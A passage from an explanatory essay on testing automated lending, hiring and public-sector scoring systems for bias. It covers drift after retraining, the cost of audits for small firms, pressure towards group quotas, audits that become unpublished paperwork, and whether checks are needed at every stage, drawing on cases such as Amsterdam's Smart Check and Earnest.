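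The gaps changed over time even when the models did not. Updating the models sometimes reduced the gaps and sometimes widened them. A lender should therefore test for disparities after retraining, even when the retraining was meant to improve the model. The models studied made medical predictions, so the gaps may change by different amounts in lending or hiring.

A simple rule-based system can also remain biased for years if nobody tests it properly. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes one that the Dutch student finance agency used to select students for checks. The system contributed to indirect discrimination from 2012 to 2023, though this doesn't show that its rules became more biased over that period.

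### The cost for small firms

A small employer may have no statistician and too few applicants for monthly bias figures to be useful. If the law required it to run the same checks as a large bank, it might stop using automated tools and rely on managers' impressions instead, which may not be fairer.

There are few good figures on the cost of checks. Amsterdam's €500,000 covered the development of the whole system, so it is a poor guide to the cost of testing alone. But some checks are clearly cheap. An employer can read its own knockout rules in an afternoon, and a vendor can test a tool once and share the results with hundreds of customers, though each employer still needs to check its own settings.

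The cost of bias checks is a good reason to vary how thorough they are. A firm with thirty applicants a year could review its rules, rely on the vendor's test results and try the system on invented CVs instead of running a full statistical programme, though it would miss some problems that a large firm could detect.

### Pressure towards quotas

Critics of regular checks share the CFPB's worry that firms will start selecting people by group to even out their results. A manager who has to explain every ratio below 0.8 has a reason to do this.

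Earnest's settlement shows that regulators can require regular tests without setting a target approval rate for any group. Earnest must remove certain inputs, test its models and correct violations, but it can still refuse applicants who are unlikely to repay.

Amsterdam's correction comes closer to what the critics fear. The city weighted training cases by nationality until the model produced similar shares of wrongful flags across groups. It was aiming for a numerical result by group, though it did not set a quota for how many people to investigate. Full-time parents fared worse afterwards.

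Firms can reduce the risk by treating a disparity as a reason to look for its cause. If a faulty input or rule caused it, the firm can fix that without favoring anyone. If the disparity remains after a thorough search, the firm may have to justify it, and pressure to adjust the results by group will be harder to resist.

### Checks that become paperwork

Adding checks can also add paperwork that nobody acts on. Earnest allegedly had a certification policy but produced no certificates. In a 2024 study of New York City's law on hiring tools, cited by Galdón-Clavell, Wright and colleagues found that only 5% of covered employers had publicly posted their audits. Of the published audits, 96% showed passing ratios. Employers with poor results may have chosen not to publish, so the high pass rate is weak evidence that the tools are unbiased.

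Even sincere bias checks can distract from more basic questions. Amsterdam's Participation Council argued that the city should not use Smart Check at all, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, worried that the project's many protocols had obscured political questions such as when profiling is justified. Bias tests can't settle these questions, because a model could treat every group equally and still lead to too many people being investigated.

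This is a serious problem, but dropping checks would not solve it. To be useful, a check must be able to change what the organization does. In Amsterdam, the pilot's results led the city to abandon a project it had worked on for years. Before testing, a lender should decide what finding would make it remove an input, delay a launch or stop using the model. Outside access also helps. The Massachusetts attorney general can ask for Earnest's raw data, so the company cannot rely on a reassuring summary.

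### One check compared with several

There is little direct evidence comparing a single bias check with several. A good experiment would take many similar systems, check some once and others at each stage, then count the remaining disparities and the people they affected.

The Barcelona audit comes closest to showing that checks are needed at every stage, because it examined seven stages of one hiring process and found problems that did not appear in the overall gender figures. But it had no comparison group, and Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, a company that carries out audits. The surgery study shows that a single measurement of gaps between groups can go out of date, but it did not test whether reviews during design or development would have helped.

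The case for checks at every stage therefore depends mainly on reasoning and individual examples. These show that a single check can miss important problems, but not how many more problems each extra check would find or how a firm with a limited budget should divide its money between the three stages.
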